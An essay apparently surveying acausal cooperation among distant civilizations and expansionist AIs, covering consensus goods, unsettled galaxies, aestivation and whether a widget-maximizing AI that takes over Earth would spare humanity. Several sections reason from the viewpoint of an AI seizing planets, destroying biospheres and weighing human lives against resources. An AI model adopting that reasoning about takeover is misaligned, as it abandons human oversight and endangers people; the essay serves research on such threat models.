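A good can also appeal to several agents that share no values, if it satisfies each agent's own. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Suppose a widget AI and a staple AI control 1,000 galaxies each, and they discover an object that the widget AI values 80% as much as a widget and the staple AI values 80% as much as a staple. If they fill all 2,000 galaxies with it, each gets as much value as it would from 1,600 galaxies of its favorite object, instead of 1,000.

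For *n* agents with equal resources, a hybrid good that achieves a fraction *e* of what each ideally wants multiplies everyone's utility by *ne*. With two agents, the good is worth making only if *e* is more than half, and the gain is at most twofold, as with pleasure and freedom. Each new agent raises this limit but also adds requirements that the good must meet, so *e* will usually fall as *n* rises.

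Consensium fits the same formula. It gives each of the million people only a thousandth of what they could ideally have, so it is a very poor hybrid, but *ne* is still 1,000. Its advantage is that adding another person who already shares the value doesn't make it worse.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a hybrid society whose members have plenty of both. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* quotes a similar example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which one civilization prizes happiness and another prizes close relationships. The first could include close relationships without losing much happiness, and would gladly do so if the second spent a tenth of its effort on happiness.

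Forethought doubts that linear values will often combine so well. If bliss and wisdom are each best produced by a different, very particular arrangement of matter, a mixture may be far worse at producing both. Similar values can be harder to combine than dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no act of worship can honour both. Either of them could more easily reach an agreement with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Two AIs that each wanted a different design of widget might have the same trouble.

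### The case for universalist values

Oesterheld reached a similar conclusion about shared values in 2017, starting from the compromise utility function. He imagines people who share a few concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, and who each have many others that they don't share, such as self-interest and loyalty to a group. The idiosyncratic concerns may have just as much weight in total as they had before the compromise. But any one of them has very little, and a single action can rarely satisfy many of them. An action that serves a shared concern collects weight from everybody, so it usually raises the compromise function by more. Oesterheld calls widely shared values universalist. (Universe-wide values, by contrast, need not be widely shared.)

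Some idiosyncratic values also have opponents. Many people like Marxism or the United States, but many others dislike them, so it isn't obvious that the compromise function would count a galaxy devoted to either as good.

Oesterheld sorts human values using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Most people who value loyalty or authority value loyalty to their own group and respect for its leaders. A distant AI could do little for such values even if they were common, since it would have to supply the right leaders. It could more easily promote care and fairness, although a progressive may see inequality as unfair while a libertarian sees redistribution as unfair.

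Oesterheld doesn't think the boundary between universalist and particular values is sharp. Some people care about preserving other people's traditions, for example, which makes a universalist value out of particular ones. He also warns that the argument assumes each agent's values are a simple weighted sum. An agent might instead care almost exclusively about its own welfare until that welfare reached some threshold, in which case it would keep enough resources to reach the threshold.

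### What distant civilizations might agree on

Flourishing minds are the obvious candidate for a good that many civilizations value. Evolved civilizations probably contain creatures that can do well or badly, and many may care how distant creatures fare. But they may disagree about what flourishing is. Forethought points out that even two classical utilitarians, who both want only to maximize happiness, may disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. These details are crucial for linear values. If the best experiences are many times more valuable than ordinary ones, and each civilization has its own idea of what they are, a galaxy full of one civilization's favourite experience may have very little value to another.

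Knowledge in a region that a civilization can never contact benefits that civilization only if it values knowledge for its own sake. Most plans require knowledge, whatever their goal, and Forethought thinks civilizations capable of ECL might share a taste for useful things such as survival, growth and knowledge. But a civilization that wants knowledge only as a means can't use knowledge it can never access. Duplicate discoveries also add little value, and if the same laws of physics hold everywhere, many regions will discover much the same things.

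Finnveden describes a view on which far more aliens may want to reduce suffering than share one's vision of a good future. On this view, a good future has to get many complicated, specifically human things right, while suffering is bad by itself. He cites a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers that certain beings not feel pain, but says the happiness he values highly is more complicated.

In Finnveden's example, ten times as many actors share the concern about suffering, but one's decisions correlate half as strongly with theirs because they are less similar to oneself. ECL would therefore multiply the value of efforts to reduce suffering by five (10 × ½), relative to efforts to create that future. Finnveden made up the numbers for illustration and says he has thought less about this implication than about the others he lists.

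Relieving suffering would affect only some of the AI's choices, because a galaxy with no minds contains no suffering to relieve. The AI could avoid building widget factories that run on suffering minds and help any creatures already living in its region. This might use few of its 1,000 galaxies, leaving the rest for other goods.

A consensus might also cover conduct. *Acausal normalcy* argues that acausal reasoning adds a little support for broadly agreeable human values such as nonviolence and cooperation. A commenter on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* doubts that even a norm against stealing would be universal, and gives the example of regularly shutting down AI coding agents that are going in the wrong direction and taking back their resources. A civilization of countless agents all serving one superintelligence might work this way throughout. It might consider asking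 permission wasteful, or never see taking things as a moral question. An expansionist AI could easily come from such a civilization, or be one. If a large share of the cooperators are like this, norms that seem obvious to humans may be idiosyncratic.

### Agents with smaller circles or fixed budgets

Some agents may share a value even if no value is common to everyone. Forethought's example has ten billion people, a tenth of whom are nationalists for the same country. A nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to her own simulations, 0.01 if it goes to her nation and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. If she coordinates with her billion compatriots, the value of a unit spent on the nation rises to 10 million (10⁹ × 0.01). If she coordinates with everyone, the value of a unit spent on consensium rises to only 1 million (10¹⁰ × 0.0001), so she will choose the nation.

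Suppose the AI also values well-made machines of any kind, a tenth as much as widgets, and that 2,000 agents share this value for every widget AI. If all of their decisions correlate equally, making machines would leave the AI 200 times better off than making widgets. Making consensium, with a multiplier of 10,000, would leave it only ten times better off, so the AI would make machines. Gains from cooperation therefore don't guarantee that it will choose the good with the broadest appeal.

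Compromise can shift resources to a consensus good only if civilizations' values partly overlap. If their values converge completely, they will all make the same good without cooperating, and if they have nothing in common, no consensus good exists.

Some agents would ignore the multiplier even if they shared the value. People today seldom give away a much larger part of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they had thought. Forethought models this as spending fixed fractions of one's resources on idiosyncratic and consensus goods, whatever each achieves. Suppose the AI spends *g* of its 1,000 galaxies on consensium, that the multiplier is *M*, and that its utility is

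*α* ln(1,000 − *g*) + *β* ln(*Mg*).

Because ln(*Mg*) equals ln *M* + ln *g*, the multiplier only adds a constant, so the best *g* is 1,000*β*/(*α* + *β*) whether *M* is one or a trillion. If *β* is 1% of the total weight, the AI will make ten galaxies of consensium and 990 of widgets.

Forethought also derives fixed shares from a bargain inside a person, between one part that cares about idiosyncratic goods and another that cares about consensus goods. The second part counts only what the person herself spends, so, as Forethought notes, the good is no longer really public. Finnveden describes something similar in himself. He says that learning how large the future could be has already moved him about as far from selfishness as such arguments can, so ECL can't move him much further. An AI that copied human habits of giving might behave this way, but an AI with linear values would not.

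If the idiosyncratic value is satiable, cooperation may be unnecessary. An AI that wanted only 100 galaxies of widgets would spend the other 900 on consensium at any multiplier. Concentrated power could then produce more consensium than divided power. If five such AIs with different idiosyncratic goods divided the region, and the multiplier was too low to change their priorities, they would use 500 galaxies for their own goods and leave only 500 for consensium.

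### Shared goods that others would find worthless

The multiplier does not depend on whether the consensus good is actually good. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as values that agents could conceivably share. It also imagines people agreeing to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave large parts of space as nature preserves. Its authors would consider the punishment bad and the preserves worthless, and would have preferred everyone to spend the resources on personal consumption, which they consider mildly good. Civilizations that value empty space for itself would disagree that the preserves are worthless.

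They don't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But they worry that a group that shares one good may also share one fear, which would make it easier to threaten.

If some moral truth holds for everyone, many agents might give it at least a little weight, which would make it a natural consensus good. Forethought is more hopeful about this in acausal cooperation than in cooperation among humans, who might agree to create happy humans even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources. A consensus that included very different species would be less likely to have that bias. But if moral truth is only what each agent would want on reflection, humans have to hope that most cooperators want similar things to them. If most cooperators are AIs with goals that their makers never intended, the good with the highest multiplier could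 be one that no human values.

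## Leaving regions unsettled

A civilization that values empty space for its own sake would want the AI to leave some of its 1,000 galaxies alone. But an astronomer looking at a galaxy full of ordinary stars couldn't tell why nobody had touched it. Four different policies would look the same from outside:

| Policy | Who controls the galaxy | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never claim it | Nobody, ever | Its stars burn out unused |
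| Keep it as a reserve | The AI | The AI guards it and leaves it as it is |
| Leave it for others | Another civilization, eventually | The other civilization uses it |
| Delay its use | The AI | The AI uses it much later |

### Galaxies that nobody claims

An abandoned galaxy adds nothing to a compromise utility function unless some cooperator values it as it is. Nearly any use would score higher, so joining a compromise gives the AI no new reason to abandon galaxies.

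An AI might still stop expanding early for reasons of its own. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that old societies and advanced AIs may gain so little from extra resources that they have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no sign of them. But Vallstrom's evidence is mostly about humans, whose life satisfaction rises only with the logarithm of their income, so it has little bearing on an AI that values resources linearly.

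A compromise weakens the argument for leaving regions unsettled even for a satiable AI, because others can use what it doesn't need. Take S, the satiable AI from the two-region case, and suppose that settling each galaxy lowers its utility by 0.002 units. Acting alone, S would settle 499 galaxies and leave 501 unclaimed, because settling another would lower its total utility. Now suppose S and the widget AI agree to use 100 galaxies in each region for S's value. S then settles all 1,000 of its galaxies and makes widgets in 900 of them. Its utility, net of the losses from settling, rises from 5.22 to 7.23.

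### Galaxies left for a neighbour

Only civilizations close enough to reach a galaxy can use it if the AI leaves it free. Distant cooperators still matter to the choice, because if the AI makes room for its neighbours, that is evidence that similar AIs elsewhere make room for theirs, and some of those neighbours may want widgets. Finnveden applies this reasoning to human extinction and thinks ECL should make people slightly less worried about extinction from causes other than AI, since aliens would settle some of the space that humanity left empty.

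Other civilizations would not settle all the space that the AI left empty. Finnveden estimates that aliens could never reach about a third of the space that we could reach before them. If the same is true of the AI's 1,000 galaxies, other civilizations would eventually settle about 667 of them, and the remaining 333 would stay empty forever. Leaving all 1,000 alone would therefore lose about a third of their value, even if the AI valued a neighbour's use of a galaxy as much as its own.

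Finnveden lowers the figure from a third to about a tenth when he considers extinction, because he thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve on Earth and expand in our place. That adjustment doesn't apply to an AI that survives and chooses to leave galaxies unsettled, unless it would also let a successor species on its home planet take them.

The estimate of a third comes from a simulation in Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). He scattered about 100,000 points, each standing for a group of galaxies, through a sphere 40 billion light years in radius, and ran the simulation from the Big Bang until the universe was about 60 billion years old. At every step, each point had a small chance of producing a civilization that spread at 80% of the speed of light. Finnveden then compared when a civilization first reached each point with when probes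 from Earth would arrive.

The result depends heavily on how common such civilizations are. No aliens have reached the Milky Way, which suggests that they are rare. But Finnveden gives extra weight to hypotheses on which many civilizations are in our position, and there would be more of these if aliens were more common. Combining these considerations, he found that probes from Earth would arrive first at only 5% of the space they could reach. Without those probes, other civilizations would eventually have occupied 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. Under different assumptions about travel and planet formation, the 64% ranged from about 50% to 80%. In a comment, Finnveden allowed for a range of 30% to 95%, which would mean 50 to 700 of the AI's galaxies would otherwise stay empty.

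Other recent models also suggest that much of space is contested. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) notes that humanity seems to have appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe. Expanding civilizations would explain this, because a young civilization can find the universe empty only before they fill it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* extends this work and compares several ways of reasoning from our own existence. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the researcher Jim Buhler, who reads both models as implying that we should expect to meet expanding aliens eventually, and that they will settle our corner of the universe if we don't.

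The same post quotes Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe. If the AI were alone, nobody else would use its 1,000 galaxies, so leaving them for others would waste them all.

An AI that accepts ECL has a particular reason to use Finnveden's weighting, because if more agents are in its position, its choice is evidence about more agents. But the weighting matters most before the AI has observed its surroundings. Once it had spread through 1,000 galaxies, it would know much more about its neighbours than we can learn from any of these models.

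### Whether it matters who settles

Suppose that the AI gives a galaxy the value *v* if it settles it and *a* if another civilization does, and that *q* is the chance that someone else would settle it otherwise. Adapting a formula of Finnveden's, settling the galaxy is worth

*v* − *qa*.

If *q* is two thirds, settling the galaxy is worth *v* to an AI that places no value on the neighbour's use of it, and a third of *v* to one that values that use as much as its own. Leaving the galaxy unsettled is better only if the AI values the neighbour's use more than 1.5 times as much as its own. If a neighbour is certain to come, leaving the galaxy unsettled is better whenever *a* is greater than *v*.

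This is a serious problem for the idea that compromise favours restraint. If the AI and its neighbour maximize the same compromise function, they will put the galaxy to the same use, so *a* equals *v*. The AI then gains nothing by leaving galaxies to the neighbour, and it loses any that the neighbour never reaches. If the neighbour serves only its own values, its use of the galaxy will score no higher than the best use under the compromise, and probably lower. The AI then has more reason to settle the galaxy first.

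AIs with linear values would not benefit from a mutual policy of leaving neighbours the galaxies they could reach, either. Each widget-maximizer would gain some galaxies and lose others, and on average would be no better off, for the same reason that two linear AIs gain nothing by swapping identical galaxies.

One argument for leaving space is that the neighbour knows its own values better than the AI does. Finnveden notes that one can serve other people's values by supporting the people who hold them. He has only basic guesses about what aliens want, such as more space rather than less. An AI that knew nothing else about its neighbour could give it some galaxies and let it decide how to use them. But neighbours who meet can also tell each other what they want, and the AI could settle a galaxy first and hand it over later.

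The claim that it doesn't matter who settles also depends on how the cooperators set their weights. Oesterheld suggested giving each value a gain in proportion to the resources its supporters contribute. If newly claimed galaxies counted as contributions, an AI could raise the weight on widgets by claiming more galaxies, and its neighbour could do the same for its own values. The compromise would then encourage a race to claim galaxies. If the AIs fixed the weights before anyone owned anything, this incentive would disappear.

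### What a race would waste

Neighbours can gain by not competing for a galaxy, even if it doesn't matter who settles it. How much they gain depends on what the competition would use up or destroy.

A long head start can be decisive. Suppose a civilization sees another begin to expand 3 billion light years away, and immediately sets out itself. The light that carries the news is already 3 billion years old, give or take the expansion of space, so the rival's probes have been travelling for all that time. Olson derives formulas for the border between two such civilizations, on the assumption that both expand at the same speed. They imply the following for a latecomer that would otherwise have had 1,000 galaxies:

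| Speed of both civilizations | Galaxies left for the latecomer |
|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 351 |
| 90% of the speed of light | 64 |
| 99% of the speed of light | 6 |

Faster travel hurts the latecomer because the rival's probes follow more closely behind the light that reveals them. Setting out a year earlier matters much less, since it moves the border by at most half a light year in a domain billions of light years across. The AI therefore has little reason to rush its launch by a year, but good reason to make its probes fast.

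Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what happens when colonists compete for speed. In his model, "seeds" land at an oasis, such as a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. The number of seeds that an oasis successfully delivers to the next one is

*G* = *N*/*A*,

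where *N* is the number it launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose each colony launches a million seeds and a thousand survive. Some colonists could fly faster, lose more seeds on the way and still increase in number. They would take the empty oases first. Others could then outrun them in the same way. The process stops only when *G* equals 1, meaning that on average one of the million seeds survives to found a new colony. All the growth at each oasis then goes into replacing seeds that die between oases.

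Because few colonists stay behind, and those who do hurry to catch up, the model predicts large regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier. An astronomer might mistake this for deliberate restraint, when the colonists would have left those resources unused because they were racing to expand.

Hanson's result requires colonies whose values vary or change and that are free to act on those values. An AI whose copies all kept the same goal would not have to race itself. It could send a thin, fast wave of probes to claim galaxies and use them properly later. Claiming them might take few resources, because launching probes needs so little energy. The waste Hanson describes is a greater danger if the copies' goals diverge or if many rivals are expanding close together. Rivals that all maximized the same function, with fixed weights, would have no reason to race one another.

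War could waste more resources than racing. Finnveden notes that the AI's neighbours might fight for any galaxy they would have settled in its absence, which he estimates to be about 667 of the 1,000. He cites the philosopher Phil Torres, who seems to expect most civilizations to attack their neighbours pre-emptively.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković are more hopeful in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They argue that two large, mature civilizations would have nearly equal resources where they met, and that either might be able to destroy its own galaxies rather than let an invader take them. If both wanted only resources, neither would then gain by invading. The threat of destruction would not deter a civilization that wanted the resources destroyed. They give the example of a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering meeting one that plans to create a great deal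 of it.

A compromise helps most in this last case. If the second civilization gave enough weight to preventing suffering, it would change its plans, and the first would no longer have a reason to attack. If the galaxies are identical and both AIs only want more of them, a compromise can save at most the resources that fighting would use up or destroy. For example, if a war would destroy a tenth of the 667 contested galaxies, peace would save about 67. Neighbours that can talk might reach the same peace by bargaining, without any acausal reasoning.

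### Galaxies kept as reserves

A reserve is different from an abandoned galaxy because someone has to claim and guard it. If the AI merely stayed away, the next civilization to arrive could dismantle the galaxy.

Under a compromise, the AI would leave a galaxy untouched only if that scored higher than the best alternative. Suppose a galaxy of consensus good is worth 1 unit to every cooperator, and 5% of cooperators also value untouched galaxies. If all cooperators have equal weight, those 5% would have to value an untouched galaxy at more than 20 units for the AI to preserve it. If the value they placed on untouched galaxies were linear in the number preserved, the AI would preserve all 1,000 galaxies above that threshold and none below it.

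The result could be more moderate if the wish for reserves is satiable. Suppose *r* reserved galaxies add 10 ln(1 + *r*) to the compromise function, and every other galaxy adds 1 by serving other values. The AI should keep nine galaxies as reserves, because a tenth would add slightly less than 1. A value of this kind would protect part of every region and leave 99% of the region for other uses.

There is little evidence that many civilizations would want even this much, and researchers at Forethought consider nature preserves in space worthless. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) is more sympathetic. It says one might hope that a powerful civilization would use a small fraction of its resources to preserve a few stars and supernovae as a public art project.

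The AI might be able to preserve the stars without preserving everything around them. In an inventory by Sandberg and his co-authors, stars make up about 0.8% of the mass in the space that probes could reach at 80% of the speed of light. Dark matter makes up 85%, and thin gas between the galaxies 14%. An AI that could use the gas and dark matter could therefore leave every star intact and give up less than 1% of the mass. But removing the dark matter could weaken the gravity that holds a galaxy's stars together, and nobody knows whether an AI could make anything out of dark matter. If the AI could use only stars and planets, sparing the stars would mean giving up almost all the mass it could use.

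A reserve also doesn't have to last forever. According to Finnveden, stars will continue to form for 1 to 100 trillion years. An AI could leave a galaxy alone until its stars had burned out, then use what remained. The AI would only have to wait, and someone who wanted the galaxy to shine for its natural lifetime might not object.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and his co-authors give an AI a reason to wait even if nobody values untouched galaxies. They suggest that advanced civilizations may already have spread through space and be waiting for the universe to cool before they use most of their resources. They call this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

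The reason has to do with the energy needed for computation. Erasing one bit of information requires at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *k* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by running in ways that can be reversed, but correcting errors still requires some. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, it will cool for about 1.4 trillion years and then level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Each joule could then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today.

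If widgets were computations, a gain of this size would let the AI make far more of them by waiting than by using its galaxies now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass alone to energy in that cold era would power more computation than the observable universe could power today. Waiting would also waste little if the AI could eventually convert the stars' remaining mass to energy, because a star converts only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime.

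Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument is wrong about the AI's basic resource, which is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy measures how far things are from equilibrium. A hot object and a cold one together have negentropy, because a heat engine can run on the difference in their temperatures until they are equally warm. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, however warm the background radiation is. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the AI must get rid of the resulting disorder by heating the background. The AI could instead put the disorder into the matter it controls, which today is full of differences in temperature. It can do this at any time without giving up anything it could have gained by waiting.

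Waiting starts to help only when the AI controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it, leaving all that matter at one temperature. The only difference left to exploit would then be between the matter and the cooling background. At that stage, waiting would allow far more erasures. If the AI exploited each small drop in the background temperature as it came, it would gain almost nothing after its first round of erasures, because halving the size of a drop quarters what it yields. If it waited until the cooling ended, the number of erasures would be inversely proportional to the final temperature.

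Even then, an AI with spare matter could build a large container, trap some of the background radiation in it and exchange heat with the container. It would need to wait only once it had run out of matter for containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilization an additional incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, including otherwise useless matter. They are unsure whether even the remaining reason to wait would hold in a more realistic model of the universe.

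The reply rests on ordinary thermodynamics and removes the main reason for an AI to leave its galaxies idle today. It applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, including making physical widgets as well as computing. In both papers the AI expands first, so aestivation was never an argument for claiming less space. Sandberg and colleagues expect a waiting civilization to leave machines on guard, which would keep neighbours out and might stop younger civilizations from launching self-copying probes.

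A compromise can give the AI a different reason to wait, which is to learn what its cooperators value. If the AI already controls its galaxies and can convert mass into energy, letting all their stars burn out would lose it less than 0.1% of their mass. That would be a small loss if the AI learned to use the rest much better. Waiting would be far more wasteful for an AI that could get energy only from fusion, because the stars would be burning its fuel.

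### Claiming now and sharing later

Bostrom has suggested nearly the opposite of leaving space alone. In the unfinished draft *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), he guesses at norms that the most powerful agents in existence, whom he calls the cosmic host, might share. One guess is that a civilization should contribute to a common pool by securing resources and later placing them under the control of those norms.

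An AI that followed this advice would claim all 1,000 galaxies, just as it would by default, but would use them differently. The case for claiming the 333 galaxies that nobody else would ever reach is strong, because they would otherwise serve no one's values. Claiming the other 667 gives the AI more options. It could keep a galaxy from a neighbour that would serve only itself, or give it to one that cooperates and knows better than the AI how to use it. If the AI left the galaxy unclaimed, whichever neighbour arrived first would take it.

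The policy's obvious weakness is that the AI takes everything before it shares anything. A neighbour that arrived to find every galaxy occupied couldn't easily tell whether the AI was holding them in trust or had conquered them, and might fight. Bostrom also advises civilizations to be modest, not to insist too much on having their own way, and not to harm things the host is likely to care about. Inhabited worlds are probably among them.

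The AI would also have to find out what the norms were. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists this among the assumptions that Bostrom's later work on the subject needs, along with the assumptions that such civilizations can coordinate and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. If the AI never discovered any norms, it would keep control of its galaxies and might use them as if it had never meant to share them.

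Waiting could also weaken the AI's motive to cooperate, if it cooperates only because its decisions are correlated with those of other agents and it learns in the meantime what they decided. An updateless AI would share its galaxies anyway. Any other AI would do better to commit at the start, for instance by giving its probes the compromise function before they leave. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could hold even after the colonies lose contact with one another.

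## Sparing living worlds and worlds where life could arise

An AI that claims every galaxy it can reach may find planets that are already inhabited, and it could destroy the inhabitants without wishing to harm them. *But why would the AI kill us?* explains that when the AI encloses a star or tears it apart for energy, any biosphere it hasn't burned for fuel freezes. The AI has a reason to burn the biosphere as well whenever that would yield more energy than it takes, even though the star holds far more.

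Whether a compromise would change how an expansionist AI treats a world depends on what the AI finds. It might find a civilization that has not yet reached space, a biosphere without reflective minds, or a lifeless planet where life could begin later.

### The strong and the weak

If the AI takes a planet with a civilization on it, the inhabitants die, and everything they would have gone on to do is lost. Most people would consider that terrible. A total utilitarian would too, but would accept it if the AI could create more welfare from the same star system. *Being nicer than Clippy* notes that an AI that wants only paperclips is much like a total utilitarian, since both would fill the universe with one highly optimized pattern.

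The inhabitants have nothing to offer the AI in return for their lives. Oesterheld gives a reason to spare them anyway in the thought experiment "Intergalactic relations". Many civilizations have developed at different times, so some are far more powerful than others. Most hide to some extent, and nobody knows which is the strongest. The leader of one finds a primitive civilization that can't yet harness the energy of its star and still suffers from diseases that the leader's machines could cure instantly. It is almost defenceless, and the leader's advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources.

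Oesterheld thinks the leader should spare weaker civilizations if the decisions of different civilizations correlate strongly enough. A stronger civilization may one day find the leader's civilization and face the same choice. If the leader spares weaker civilizations, that is evidence that stronger ones do too.

Oesterheld's "donation tree" has the same structure. Each player on a long list can either take $5 or give $2 each to at least three players, all further down the list. The average player receives about $6 or more if everyone gives, compared with $5 if everyone takes. If the players know their positions, cooperation breaks down, starting with the top player, as on the donation ladder.

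This may be one reason for civilizations to hide. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would learn that it was the strongest and could stop being kind. An AI with 1,000 galaxies is presumably among the strongest, and the longer it explores without meeting an equal, the less reason it has to fear a stronger one.

The AI's universe-wide values partly make up for this. Unlike the players on the list, who care only about their own bank balances, the AI cares about widgets everywhere, and some weak civilizations elsewhere may want widgets. So it would have some interest in how the strong treat the weak even if it knew that nobody could threaten it.

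But that interest is small. Suppose sparing one civilization leads the AI to expect that a strong AI elsewhere will spare a civilization that makes widgets. The AI gives up one star system's worth of widgets here and gains at most the same amount there, so it is no better off. Such a rule also wouldn't protect the AI's own 1,000 galaxies, because a stronger AI would lose far more by leaving those alone than by sparing a single planet. A linear AI gains from sparing the weak only if some cooperators value a civilization's survival more than the AI values one star system's worth of widgets, and other cooperators make widgets in return.

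### What a star system costs

A large galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, so leaving one star system alone costs about a hundred-billionth of a galaxy. If all the AI's galaxies are this large, that is one part in 10¹⁴ of everything it has. The total cost depends on how many worlds it spares. With made-up frequencies, it would be:

| What the AI spares | Star systems spared | Cost, out of 1,000 widget-units |
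|---|---|---|
| One civilization in all | 1 | 0.00000000001 |
| One civilization in each galaxy | 1,000 | 0.00000001 |
| A biosphere around one star in a million | 100 million | 0.001 |
| A promising lifeless planet around one star in ten | 10 trillion | 100 |

The AI could also spare a planet without giving up the whole star system. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The AI could collect most of the rest, leave a gap for the planet, and use what remained of the star after it burned out.

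The main drawback for an AI of sparing the inhabitants of its home planet is that doing so may delay its first factories and probes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that keeping humans alive would delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year, a month's delay would put a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or about 25 billion star systems, which is one part in 80 billion of the reachable region. The notes estimate that preserving the Earth would reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. An AI that reaches an inhabited planet long after launching its probes would not face this delay.

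### When sparing a world is worth it

An AI might not spare Earth even if doing so took very few of its resources. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly likes the idea of a living Earth may still prefer what it could make from the resources. The author replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up something like a billionth of one's resources. But this assumes that the AI's values have a particular form, and the small amount of resources needed to spare Earth doesn't show that they do.

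Under a compromise, the AI should spare a world if

*W* × *V* > *C*,

where *W* is the share of the total weight held by cooperators who want such worlds spared, *V* is the value they place on sparing one, and *C* is what the best other use of the star system would add to the compromise function. If *V* and *C* are both measured in galaxies put to that best use, *C* is 10⁻¹¹. Cooperators with 1% of the weight would then have to value the spared world at more than 10⁻⁹ galaxies, or 100 star systems. If they had only a millionth of the weight, they would have to value it at more than a million star systems, which is still only a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy.

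Finnveden's guess that decisions correlate a third as strongly across different values would raise the threshold of 100 star systems to about 300.

People with common-sense values might well meet these thresholds. Many of them would rather save billions of people than have a million more star systems put to some excellent use far away. A total utilitarian probably wouldn't, because a million star systems could support far more people than one planet.

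Finnveden states much the same condition in words. ECL might lead an AI to give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, but only if some distant agents with universe-wide values prefer preserving civilizations like ours to the other things they could get from the same resources. The condition is easier to meet if limited resources in each region can fully satisfy those agents' values, because such agents may want every existing civilization left in peace and have little use for more galaxies.

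The inhabitants' wish to survive might also count if they cooperate acausally themselves. Humans have shown that a civilization can reason this way without being able to leave its planet. Oesterheld would even include agents who cooperate only within their own universe because they have no evidence that other universes exist. Still, he expects two AIs built on the same decision theory to correlate more closely than two humans do, and an AI may have less in common with a planet-bound species than with another AI. It would then have less to gain from helping that species.

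### Copies, shelters and replacements

Even cooperators who care about the inhabitants may not insist on keeping their planet intact. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI could keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. It could also scan their brains and run them as computer simulations, perhaps using only a trillionth of its resources. Someone who cares only about what the inhabitants experience might find simulation just as good, or better if the simulated world were more pleasant. The notes count being scanned and simulated as death unless the people agree to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

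Simulating the inhabitants takes fewer resources than sparing the planet, so the planet is worth sparing only for the value a simulation would lose. If cooperators with 1% of the weight thought a simulation preserved 90% of what mattered, they would have to value the civilization at 1,000 star systems, instead of 100, to justify sparing the planet. If they thought it preserved only 20%, 125 would be enough.

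A recording takes even fewer resources than a running simulation. An AI might store scans of everyone it killed in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. That would be ordinary trade, and it would help the dead only if the buyers ran the scans. A recording that is never run could preserve a civilization's languages and discoveries, but its people would not be alive.

The AI could also move the inhabitants to an artificial habitat. Nearly all of a planet's mass is deep underground, so a habitat could provide the same living space with much less material. The inhabitants would lose their home and probably most of the wild species on it. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether they chose to move, and a civilization confined to one planet would have little power to refuse an AI that controls 1,000 galaxies.

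Another option is to let the civilization die and create more life elsewhere. Cooperators who want as many flourishing societies as possible should prefer this if it makes better use of resources. They could leave the task to regions whose owners are good at it and have the widget AI make something else. But cooperators who value particular people who already exist can't accept replacements and have to save those people where they are.

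### Whether this would protect humanity

AI safety researchers have debated whether acausal reasoning would protect humans from an AI that took over the Earth. Sceptics argue that an agent cooperates with its copies only because it expects to get more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock can't respond to its choice. People who release an AI they don't understand are much like the rock. They can't tell an AI that would later share the universe from one that would betray them, so their decision to release it doesn't depend on which it is, and the AI has nothing to gain by sharing.

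This argument rules out a bargain between humans and their own AI, but a distant civilization might still bargain with the AI to spare us. The sceptics doubt that many would. Such a civilization would have to make widgets in exchange, and it may have countless other uses for its resources that it prefers. If it wants more flourishing societies, it can probably create them at home with fewer resources than it would need to persuade a widget AI to spare one.

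Supporters imagine a trade with a civilization much like ours that managed to build AI with the goals it intended. Before it succeeded, its people would have been unsure of the outcome and might have wanted insurance against failure. Afterwards, the civilization could simulate many planets on the verge of building powerful AI. It would give ten real planets to each simulated AI that took over but left the inhabitants alone.

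An AI that took over the real Earth might then be unable to tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is. If it values planets linearly and sparing the Earth costs it one planet, it should spare the Earth when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

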